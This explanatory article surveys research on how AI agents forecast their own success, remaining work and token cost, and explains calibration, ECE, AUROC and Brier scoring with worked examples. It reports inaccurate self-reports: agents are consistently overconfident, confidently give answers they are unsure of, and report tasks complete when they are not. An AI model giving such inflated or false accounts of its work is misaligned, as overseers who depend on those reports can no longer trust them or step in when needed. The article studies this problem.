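# How well AI agents forecast their own remaining work and chance of success

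## What is an agent asked to forecast, and how are the answers scored?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a search engine, and reading the results. People give agents jobs that run for minutes or hours without supervision. They want to know whether the job will succeed, how long it will take and what it will cost, and one easy way to find out is to ask the agent. Most research on the agents' answers dates from late 2025 and 2026, and it has usually found them too optimistic. How optimistic the answers are depends on what the researchers asked, when they asked it and how they scored the replies.

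### One task, from request to hidden tests

Anthropic's guide to testing AI agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, includes an invented task that can serve as an example. The agent has to fix a program that lets people log in when they leave the password field empty.

The harness, which is the software around the model, first sends the model this request and a list of the tools it may use. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to open the file that checks passwords. The harness carries out the command, adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the conversation back. One such cycle is a step. Over the next steps the model might search for other code that relies on the same check, edit the file, run the program's existing tests, hit an error and edit again. The cycle usually repeats until the model decides that the task is complete, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a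 paper on the cost of coding agents, describes. The harness can also stop it earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), for example, allowed at most 50 turns. The whole attempt is a run, which papers also call a trial, trajectory or rollout.

SWE-Bench Pro is a set of 1,865 programming tasks from real codebases. Deng and colleagues built each task from two consecutive versions of the code, one from before a developer resolved an issue and one from after. The agent starts from the older version and cannot see the tests that were added with the developer's fix. It gets a written list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will call, so that a sound repair does not fail because a function has a different name. After the run, the evaluation software grades the agent's changes with two groups of tests. Tests in the first group failed before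 the developer's fix and must now pass. For the login task, one such test submits an empty password and checks that it is refused. Tests in the second group passed before the fix and must still pass. The run succeeds only if both groups pass, whatever the agent wrote in its last message. Anthropic makes the same point with a flight-booking agent, which may announce that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

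A token is the unit of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes and that providers use for billing. Token use grows faster than the number of steps because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the model processes about 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and about 1.64 million over 40, so a forecaster who is wrong by a factor of two about the steps can be wrong by a factor of nearly four about the tokens. Providers can charge less for text the model has already processed, but *FlowPlan* notes that this does not lower the number of tokens.

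### What people ask, and when

Agents are most often asked whether the run will succeed, and they answer with a probability, called the success forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) justify the question on the grounds that knowing when not to start is useful if a failed attempt would do damage or waste a lot of effort. "Success" here nearly always means success within some limit. In their experiment on multi-step coding tasks, for example, the agent estimated its chance of succeeding within 70 tool calls.

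Other questions concern the remaining work, measured in time, steps or tokens. Someone waiting for a result wants to know how long it will take. Steps matter mainly because harnesses often set their limits in steps. Tokens matter because they determine how much a run costs, and *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) treats advance forecasts of token use as central to any transparent pricing of agents. *TokenCast* (2026) makes a forecast before the work begins and revises it using the part of the run already observed. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) list decisions that depend on forecasts of remaining work: whether to abandon a hopeless task, whether to ask for more resources, and how to divide what is left among the parts of the job. They separate the tokens that the model generates from the resources that its actions commit, such as cash, weeks or warehouse space. They also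 count only the new tokens at each turn, so their totals are much smaller than counts that include every re-reading of the conversation.

An agent may be asked which stage its work has reached. The answer describes the present, but people use it to judge how much work is left. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) had customer-service agents end every message with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act with nothing yet changed, something changed but the task unfinished, or complete. They found the true label by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the environment and checking its state. Many harnesses use the model's own signals to help decide whether a run continues, so if the agent wrongly reports completion, the harness may stop before the job is done.

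Each of these questions can come before, during or after the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests the success question at all three points on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks and proposes a use for each. A forecast before the run can prevent a doomed attempt. During the run, a falling forecast could trigger an early stop or a call to a human. Afterwards, forecasts could separate the work that needs review from the work that can be accepted unread. In the paper's opening example, a repair to a login service much like the one above, the forecast was 72% before any code existed, 78% mid-run and 92% once the repair was complete. A further query that told the model to look for bugs still returned 85%, but the repair failed.

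Researchers have to ensure that a forecast meant to come before the work really does. Kaddour and colleagues let the early forecaster read the code but not run or change anything, since otherwise it could start on a solution and judge that instead. For short coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues switched off the model's hidden reasoning, because a model can use it to solve the entire problem before stating its "advance" estimate.

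Studies that ask for forecasts during a run do so at different points. Kaddour and colleagues used forecasts from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the run's steps, points that can be identified only after the run ends. Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call, which a live system could also do.

In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models acting in simulated homes to list which requirements of the task would be met at the end, then give the probability that the list was exactly right. That probability is different from a forecast of success. An agent that correctly expects to fail can answer 95%, but its forecast of success should be close to zero.

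### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Before today's agents existed, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models can tell which questions they will answer correctly, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They used two quantities. P(True) is the probability a model gives that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without considering any particular proposed answer.

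To train and check P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues needed a true value for each question, so they had the model answer it 30 times and used its success rate. If 20 answers were right, the training data included 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". P(IK) also changed with the information the model was given. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, a model with 52 billion parameters gave a P(IK) of 18%, but 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Kadavath and colleagues also cautioned that a model might learn how hard questions are in general and nothing about itself.

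Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) from single questions to whole tasks and named the result P(IS), "probability that I succeed". For a task t, a model M and a body of information I, they define it as

P(IS) = P(an agent built on M succeeds at t | I).

Before the run, the forecaster receives the request and the code. Later, it also receives part of the run or the finished repair. The "I" in the name need not refer to the agent that did the work, because the definition requires only that the forecaster and the worker share a model. In the experiments, the forecaster is a fresh copy that has its own instructions and did not do the work. After the run, it receives the task and the repair, and it can explore the changed code.

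Other studies have the agent make estimates during the run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, has the agent give a numerical confidence estimate with every action. Yang and colleagues add each self-assessment to the history that the agent reads at the next step, so an early estimate can influence later ones, and perhaps the work as well. Lin and colleagues avoid this by recording a run without interruption, then showing the same model longer and longer portions of the recording and asking at each point how much remains. They do this because estimating also uses tokens, which a study of token use should not count.

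These designs can produce different results for the same model. A fresh copy that sees only the finished repair may miss warning signs that were visible during the run, such as a test that failed twice and then passed for no clear reason. A poor forecast from that copy is stronger evidence about how well the model reviews finished work than about what the working agent could have reported.

### Ten runs and two forecasters

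Suppose an agent makes ten runs, of which six succeed and four fail. The base rate, or share of runs that succeed, is 60%. Forecaster A gives every run a 60% chance of success. Forecaster B gives 95% to each of the six runs that go on to succeed and 85% to each of the four that fail.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the runs that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% succeed. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated on these ten runs because the runs it rated at 60% succeeded 60% of the time. Forecaster B is overconfident by 31 percentage points because its average forecast is 91% and the base rate is 60%. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an agent will look overconfident if it solves a task but is marked wrong because of a faulty answer key. They found errors in 24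 of the 50 airline tasks in one widely used customer-service benchmark, and measured calibration improved when they left those tasks out.

Overconfidence can hide errors that cancel, so researchers also report the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the forecasts into bins, typically ten of equal width, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of successes in bin b − average forecast in bin b|,

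where n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N the total. All of A's forecasts land in one bin with a gap of zero, so its ECE is 0. B fills two bins. In the upper one, six forecasts of 95% meet a success rate of 100%, a gap of 0.05. In the lower one, four forecasts of 85% meet a success rate of zero, a gap of 0.85. Weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, the gaps give an ECE of 0.37. A plot of success rate against forecast, bin by bin, is a reliability diagram, and points below its diagonal mark overconfidence, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains.

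ECE needs many runs to be reliable. With 100 runs spread evenly over ten bins, chance will often shift a bin's success rate by 15 percentage points. Because ECE adds up absolute gaps, these shifts don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can appear miscalibrated.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to runs that succeed than to runs that fail. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often that bet wins. For agents, the draw is one successful run and one failed run. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. B ranks all 24 correctly and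 scores 1. All of A's pairs are ties, which usually count as half a win each, so A scores 0.5. Ties are common in practice because models repeat round numbers. Rabanser and colleagues' printed formula counts only strict wins, so it matches the usual measure only when there are no ties.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. It responds to calibration and discrimination together, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. (Some papers turn their scores around. Rabanser and colleagues report one minus the Brier score and one minus the ECE, so that higher is better throughout.)

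| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the six successes | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Forecast for the four failures | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.31 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

A has the better Brier score, but B's forecasts are more useful for most purposes. Someone who checks only the runs that B rated below 90% will find all four failures without checking any successes. A gives every run the same forecast, so it can't show which runs to check. Its forecasts are useful only for planning across many runs, where they correctly imply six successes in ten, while B's imply nine. B's error is also easier to correct, provided someone keeps a record of past runs and learns to treat its 85% as a warning. Adjusting A's single number would still not separate the failures from the successes. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations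 Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the same constant forecast of 0.6 to show that calibration does not imply discrimination.

Cases close to A appear in real data. Kaddour and colleagues took the after-the-run forecasts of GPT-5.2-Codex, which had an ECE of 0.42, and adjusted them with a curve fitted to the outcomes. The ECE fell to 0.01. Because a rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order, the AUROC stayed at a weak 0.58. Yang and colleagues found a clearer case in Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had to judge after each action whether the task had moved forward, stood still or slipped back. After similar rescaling, its confidence figures all fell into a single bin and the ECE was 0.03%, which on its own would make the model look excellent at this. The AUROC of the original figures was 0.53, barely better than chance.

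How high an AUROC needs to be depends on how the forecasts are used. Yona and colleagues simulated a question-answering model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% of the rest are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only from about 0.95. The simulation covers factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to using an agent's forecasts to decide when a human should step in.

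Time, steps and tokens are amounts, so they need other scores. When the forecast is a range, its coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside. Coverage alone rewards overly wide ranges, since a range from zero to a billion tokens always contains the true value. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply coverage by a tightness score. This is one minus the width of the range divided by the true amount, with a minimum of zero. If 10,000 tokens remain, a range of 8,000 to 12,000 scores 0.6, while a range of 5,000 to 15,000 scores zero even though it contains the true value. Under this severe rule, a low score can mean either that the agent was wrong or that it honestly reported high uncertainty.

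### The limit set by chance

The same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, turning off deliberate randomness in the models that allowed it, and the outcomes still varied. Small differences in how the servers carry out the arithmetic are enough to change what the agent does.

Suppose, then, that an agent solves a given task in 60% of its attempts, and that nothing visible beforehand distinguishes the good attempts from the bad. A forecaster who states the probability c has an expected Brier score of

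0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c² = 0.24 + (c − 0.6)².

If an agent's true chance of success is p and it forecasts c, its expected Brier score is p × (1 − p) + (c − p)², where lower is better. Hathidara uses this identity to train agents. The second term is smallest when c equals p, so a forecaster does best by stating the probability it believes, which makes the Brier score a "proper" scoring rule. The first term doesn't depend on the forecast. When p is 0.6, a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.33, and even a forecaster that knows p exactly can expect no better than 0.24.

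Real test sets mix easy and hard tasks, which gives forecasters more opportunity to show skill. Suppose an agent solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The overall base rate is again 60%, and a constant forecast of 0.6 again scores 0.24. A forecaster who knows each task's success rate scores 0.15. Its AUROC is only about 0.81, because some hard tasks succeed and some easy ones fail, and no forecast made before the run can identify which. An AUROC below 1 before the work starts therefore does not prove poor self-knowledge. To measure how far a forecaster falls short of the best possible forecast, researchers need to run the same task repeatedly, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of its success rate.

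The best achievable score can rise once the run is under way, because the history may show that this attempt has gone wrong. Hathidara therefore separates the ability to tell hard tasks from easy ones from the ability to tell good and bad attempts at the same task apart. Before the run starts, a forecast can only do the first. An AUROC that pools every step of every run mixes the two abilities and also depends on the position of each step. A rule that ignores the agent's confidence and gives earlier steps a higher score can match or beat a real forecast on the pooled measure, but it falls to chance when the comparison covers only the opening steps.

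## Can an agent tell before it starts whether it will succeed?

An agent can tell to some extent. Models usually give higher probabilities of success to tasks they can do than to tasks they can't, but the probabilities are too high, by 51 percentage points in one 2026 test. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues saw an early form of this in models they had trained to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. The models kept some of that ability on unfamiliar kinds of question, but their probabilities there were poorly calibrated.

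Barkan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on forecasts made before any work. In December 2025 they reported two experiments with short programming tasks, one in which models only had to forecast and another in which they could lose money by acting on a bad forecast.

### Forecasts for 1,140 Python tasks

Barkan and colleagues took their tasks from BigCodeBench, a public set of Python problems. Each problem describes a function and its inputs and output, with an example of its use, and the model writes the code in a single reply. The researchers asked for the forecast and the solution in separate conversations. In the forecasting prompt, they told the model not to solve the problem and warned that failing later at a task it had said it could do would be "a very costly mistake". That wording already encourages caution, although it doesn't mention overconfidence.

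The experiment tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, and every one predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most still did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

Some of that discrimination needs no self-knowledge. For their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues identified the 271 tasks that every model available at the time had solved and the 193 that none had solved. A model could forecast well on those 464 tasks if it knew only how hard a problem is for language models in general. On the other 676, or 59% of the set, some models succeeded and others failed, so a good forecast has to reflect something about the particular model.

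More capable models did not reliably forecast better. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models within each family by their average score on four benchmarks of coding and general knowledge. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up the ranking, and the AUROC appeared to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend on either measure, but several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

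No people made forecasts on these tasks, so the models' scores can't be compared with human ones. Barkan and colleagues cite work by Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures. In that work, models predicted their own accuracy about as well as people did, or better, with AUROCs similar to those on the coding tasks.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment the model played a software contractor. It received nine offers in a row, each to solve one BigCodeBench task. For each offer it stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It earned one dollar for a correct solution, lost one dollar for an incorrect one, and earned nothing if it declined. The earlier offers, decisions, code and results stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them. It got no feedback on the tasks it declined.

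Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from the 271 that every model had solved and the 193 that none had. Nine offers, each solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and the experiment used each pattern once, so exactly half of the offers at every position were solvable, regardless of what had come before. A string of failures could show a model that its forecasts were too high, but it could not help the model guess whether the next task was solvable.

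If a model accepts a share a of the tasks it can solve and a share b of the tasks it can't, its expected profit per offer, in dollars, is

0.5 × a − 0.5 × b.

An agent that accepts every task earns nothing on average, as does one that declines every task. An agent that predicts its own success perfectly accepts every solvable task and no others, which earns $0.50 per offer, or $4.50 over the nine offers.

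GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 responded very differently to their failures. GPT-4.1 kept predicting success and accepting offers at almost the same rates. Its profit stayed near zero, even though its AUROC, which measures how well it told solvable tasks from unsolvable ones, improved slightly. Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and accepted far fewer offers. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half of them, and its profit had risen, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve.

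An invented example shows how profit can rise without any gain in discrimination. Suppose a model gets twenty offers, ten of them solvable. It forecasts a 90% chance of success for seven of the solvable tasks and 80% for the other three. For the unsolvable tasks, it forecasts 90% for three and 80% for seven. If it accepts every offer above 50%, it takes all twenty and breaks even. If it accepts only offers above 85%, it takes ten, wins seven dollars and loses three, a profit of 20 cents per offer across all twenty. The forecasts are the same in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.70 and an average of 85% against a base rate of 50%. Accepting ten offers at random would break even on average, so the higher threshold raises profit only because the model could already discriminate a little.

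The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth offer than on the first, again mostly by declining more contracts. The AUROC rose somewhat over the nine offers for most models but fell for several of the smaller ones. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, though there were exceptions such as Claude Opus 4, which did worse than every Sonnet model. No model stopped being overconfident, even though each was told to treat accepting a contract and failing as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

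### Bad decisions or bad probabilities?

A model can lose money because its probability estimates are wrong or because its decisions don't follow them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to $8. For each amount, they found the threshold that best predicted the model's decisions if it accepted offers above it and declined those below. These thresholds matched nearly all of every model's decisions.

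They then worked out how much each model appeared to value money. At the threshold p, a rational agent with wealth w is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u is the value it places on each level of wealth. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 fixes the rest. If the threshold at zero wealth is 80%, for example, then u(−1) = −4, which means that losing a dollar weighs four times as much as gaining one. An agent that cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. All of the models were risk-averse at every level of wealth. The prompt may have contributed, because it told them to decline any contract they weren't confident about.

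Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated probabilities, and that the poor results came from the probabilities themselves. With calibrated forecasts, a model that accepted only offers above some threshold higher than 50% could expect a profit on each one. The models did use thresholds, but they also gave high probabilities to tasks they couldn't do. Risk aversion explains how a small drop in Sonnet 3.5's forecasts could lead it to decline so many more offers. A risk-averse model sets a high threshold, and if many of its forecasts are just above that threshold, a small drop moves them below it.

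The evidence for rationality is thinner than it looks, though. Barkan and colleagues also report that every model valued more money above less, as a rational agent should. But the equation can be rearranged as

p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)],

and if one extra dollar has positive value, every other one must too, for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. The models could hardly have failed this check. The match between thresholds and decisions is real evidence, but it says little about a model that accepts almost everything, because a very low threshold will fit almost all of its decisions. It says more about Sonnet 3.5, which declined about half. Each model also wrote its probability and its decision on the same line, the probability first, which makes agreement between them easier.

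A model's stated chance of success may leave out information the model could have used. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical models that take a network's internal activity as input. The probes could predict success on mathematics and coding problems before the model had written anything.

### What the two experiments leave out

Barkan and colleagues ran both experiments with hidden reasoning switched off. People usually leave it on, and it might change the forecasts in either direction. In their third experiment, on longer coding tasks with reasoning allowed, the reasoning models forecast no better than the others. When asking GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for forecasts, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compromised by telling them to think briefly about the number of steps and the ways they might fail, but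 not to solve the problem.

Writing one Python function in one reply is also far from an agent's usual work, because the model can't misuse tools or build on an early mistake. The contract experiment was easier still in one respect, since it left out the 676 tasks on which the models had differed, so its AUROCs can't be compared directly with those from the full set. The newest models in either experiment, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

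Developers' reports on newer models offer little evidence on this question. The tables of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 list no test of whether a model can forecast its success before starting a task. The closest results are about answering questions. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

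### Terminal tasks in 2026

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked for the same kind of forecast on tasks that need an agent. The agent works at a computer's command line, configuring systems or repairing code, so it can't complete the task just by reasoning while it composes the forecast. It saw only the task description before forecasting. They compared GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights on such tasks, with Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B further trained for terminal work. Both 9B models are small enough to run on a consumer device. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model's average forecast is roughly its success rate plus its overconfidence.

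| Benchmark | Model | Success rate | Overconfidence, in points | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 | 86% |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 | 77% |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 | 80% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 15 | 77% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 24 | 56% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 41 | 63% |

The strongest model here was the least overconfident, which seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues, who found no general trend. But on TBLite, GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B mainly because it succeeded more often. Their success rates differed by 31 points, while their average forecasts differed by only about 6. On one task, which involved logging in over a web connection, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

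Any model that keeps forecasting around 80% will look better calibrated as its success rate climbs towards 80%, even if it gets no better at predicting its own success. Part of the improvement among the Claude models might have come from this too, though a rising success rate does not by itself raise the AUROC. Tmax-9B, however, succeeded more often and also gave lower forecasts than the model it was built from, on both benchmarks.

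The Brier scores on TBLite, where lower is better, were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, about 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. Forecasting each model's true average success rate for every task would have scored about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. If the scores compare forecasts with the results of single attempts, GLM-5.2 would have done about as well by answering 86% every time. Any knowledge the models had about individual tasks added little to the accuracy of their forecasts.

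### A model that chose its own problems

The largest gap came from a model working on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using differential equations. They asked for problems that the model had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions, with a probability for each. The model then worked on them for up to three weeks in August 2026, with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Khaitan and colleagues checked its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They excluded eight problems that the model or someone else had solved before the forecasts, and five with faulty wording.

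On the remaining 87 problems, the forecasts averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved only nine (10%). The Brier score was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The forecasts did, however, rank solved problems above unsolved ones more often than chance would, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model solved three of the 61 problems rated below 70% and six of the 25 rated from 70% to 89%.

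The model chose problems it had rated highly, which probably exaggerates its overconfidence. Even if a forecaster's errors cancelled out over all open problems, it would look too optimistic on such a list, because the list would favor problems whose chances it had overestimated. That effect would have to be very strong to account for all of the 51-point gap. The selection may also make the model look worse than it is at telling successes from failures, since the list leaves out the problems it considered unlikely. The AUROC is uncertain anyway because there were only nine successes. A standard approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because some of the problems were related.

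Even so, the ranking could have saved work. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or more, and five (7%) of the other 70. Attempting only those 17 would have produced four of the nine solutions with about a fifth of the attempts. Khaitan and colleagues report that the high forecasts often reflected a mathematical structure that the model could use, but that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first reduction for a full proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a problem about minimal hypersurfaces, which are higher-dimensional relatives of soap films. The model reduced that problem to a set of inequalities but could not prove them.

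## Does the success forecast improve as the work proceeds?

On programming tasks, an agent's forecast of its own success usually doesn't improve as the work proceeds, even though thirty steps into a run it has read the code, edited it and seen which tests fail. In the two main studies, most models were not measurably better at telling successes from failures at the end of the work than at the start, and nearly all of their forecasts stayed too high.

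### A forecast after every tool call

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents' success forecasts improve as they work. The agents attempted 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of repair tasks from real codebases. Five models came from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 with and without hidden reasoning as two models. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task and rarely needed more.

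After every call, the agent received a count of the calls it had used and estimated its chance of fixing the issue with the calls it had left. After submitting its repair, it gave a final estimate of whether the repair worked. Barkan and colleagues told the agents that good calibration was essential and that they would be judged on the accuracy of their estimates, not on how many tasks they solved.

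Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling their successes from their failures after submitting than after the first tool call: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The researchers had expected the forecasts to improve as the agents got to know each task. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident.

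The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Barkan and colleagues explain that the models gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on those they went on to fail. Four invented tasks, two solved and two failed, show how this can happen.

| | After the first call | Partway through | Just before submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts for the solved tasks | 80%, 60% | 90%, 85% | 95%, 90% |
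| Forecasts for the failed tasks | 65%, 55% | 70%, 55% | 95%, 90% |
| Average forecast | 65% | 75% | 92.5% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average forecast rises steadily away from the true success rate of 50%. The forecasts are most useful partway through, when they have risen much only for the tasks the model goes on to solve. By the end, the forecasts for failed tasks have risen to similar levels, and the model has lost even its modest initial ability to rank solved tasks above failed ones.

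Several Sonnet models recovered some of this ability after submitting, when they were asked to look back at their repair. Unlike the earlier questions, this last one was about edits already made, and the models were told that the tests were about to run. Either difference might have led them to look more carefully, but the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The step-by-step curves are also a little harder to interpret than they seem, because their late points mix the final estimates of finished runs with forecasts from runs still under way. If an agent submitted after 25 calls, for example, Barkan and colleagues copied its last running estimate to every later step up to the 70th. This keeps every task in every comparison, so the late steps don't describe only the longest and hardest runs.

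### A fresh copy as the judge

In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster was a fresh copy of the model that did the work. On their SWE-bench Pro tasks, the average fix changes 107 lines across about four files, and a run can last about 15 minutes. Forecasters could not run code before or after the work, so even one reviewing a finished fix had to judge it by reading.

The columns headed by percentages give forecasts from partway through the run.

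| Model (success rate) | Measure | Before | 25% | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Average forecast | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Average forecast | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| | AUROC | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Average forecast | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |
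| | AUROC | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

After the run, every model's average forecast was more than twice its true success rate: 73% against 35% for GPT, 77% against 22% for Gemini and 61% against 27% for Claude. The averages for GPT and Claude barely changed after the models saw the finished repair. Gemini's fell by 22 points from 99%, a starting average that left almost no room to rate one task above another. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed runs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful runs were below 30%.

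For all three models, the AUROC was slightly higher before the run than after it, but none of the differences is statistically significant. GPT's 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, while Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that all three differences point the same way. But if either direction were equally likely, three independent differences would agree one time in four, and these aren't independent because the models attempted the same 100 tasks. It is safer to conclude that no model clearly gained from seeing the repair, which is still surprising.

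One possible reason is that a plausible repair distracts the forecaster from what made the task hard. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of adding a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the run, the forecaster put the chance of success at 45%, because the repair depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on, and it had no reference for looking the name up. The forecaster that saw the repair called the logic sound and put the chance at 82%. The repair failed. A single case can't establish this explanation, but it shows how seeing the repair could make a forecast worse.

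Always forecasting a model's overall success rate would have beaten all of these judgments. For GPT, answering 35% every time would have earned a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), while GPT's own estimates scored 0.33 before the run and 0.40 after it. For Claude, the constant forecast would have scored 0.20, compared with Claude's 0.34 before and 0.36 after. For Gemini, it would have scored 0.17, compared with 0.77 before and 0.65 after. Nobody knows the exact success rate in advance, but a few dozen past runs would give a close enough estimate.

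### Falling confidence in mid-run

Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Claude's average confidence dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, the only average in the study that was below the agent's true success rate.

A falling forecast was a poor warning of failure, because the average forecasts for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points on the runs that succeeded and 38 on those that failed, so a rule that stopped a run after a steep drop would have been more likely to stop a successful one. That difference is just significant (p = 0.04), but the other two tests of this kind found no significant difference, so it may well be due to chance.

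Gemini came closest to being an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point. With only 22 successes, a standard approximation gives the 0.64 a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.78.

The falling averages also made some calibration scores misleadingly good. GPT's ECE was 0.19 three quarters of the way through the run, less than half its value after the run, and Claude's was 0.19 at the halfway point. Both models had an AUROC of about 0.52 at those points, so their forecasts barely distinguished successful runs from failed ones. The calibration scores improved because the average forecasts moved closer to the true success rate as they fell.

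Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern "cold feet" but don't test what causes it, so the explanations here are inferences from the study's design. The instructions may have contributed, because the mid-run forecaster had to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause and whether it showed signs of confusion. A recording cut off at three quarters also necessarily shows unfinished work. The post-run reviewer saw a complete repair and none of the struggle that led to it, which would fit the jump in Claude's average from 17% to 61%.

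### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried different instructions for the reviewer after the run. They asked the ordinary reviewer to estimate the probability that the repair was correct. They told the other reviewer to find problems, such as edge cases, failure modes and gaps. It explored the surrounding code and listed the flaws it found before giving a probability.

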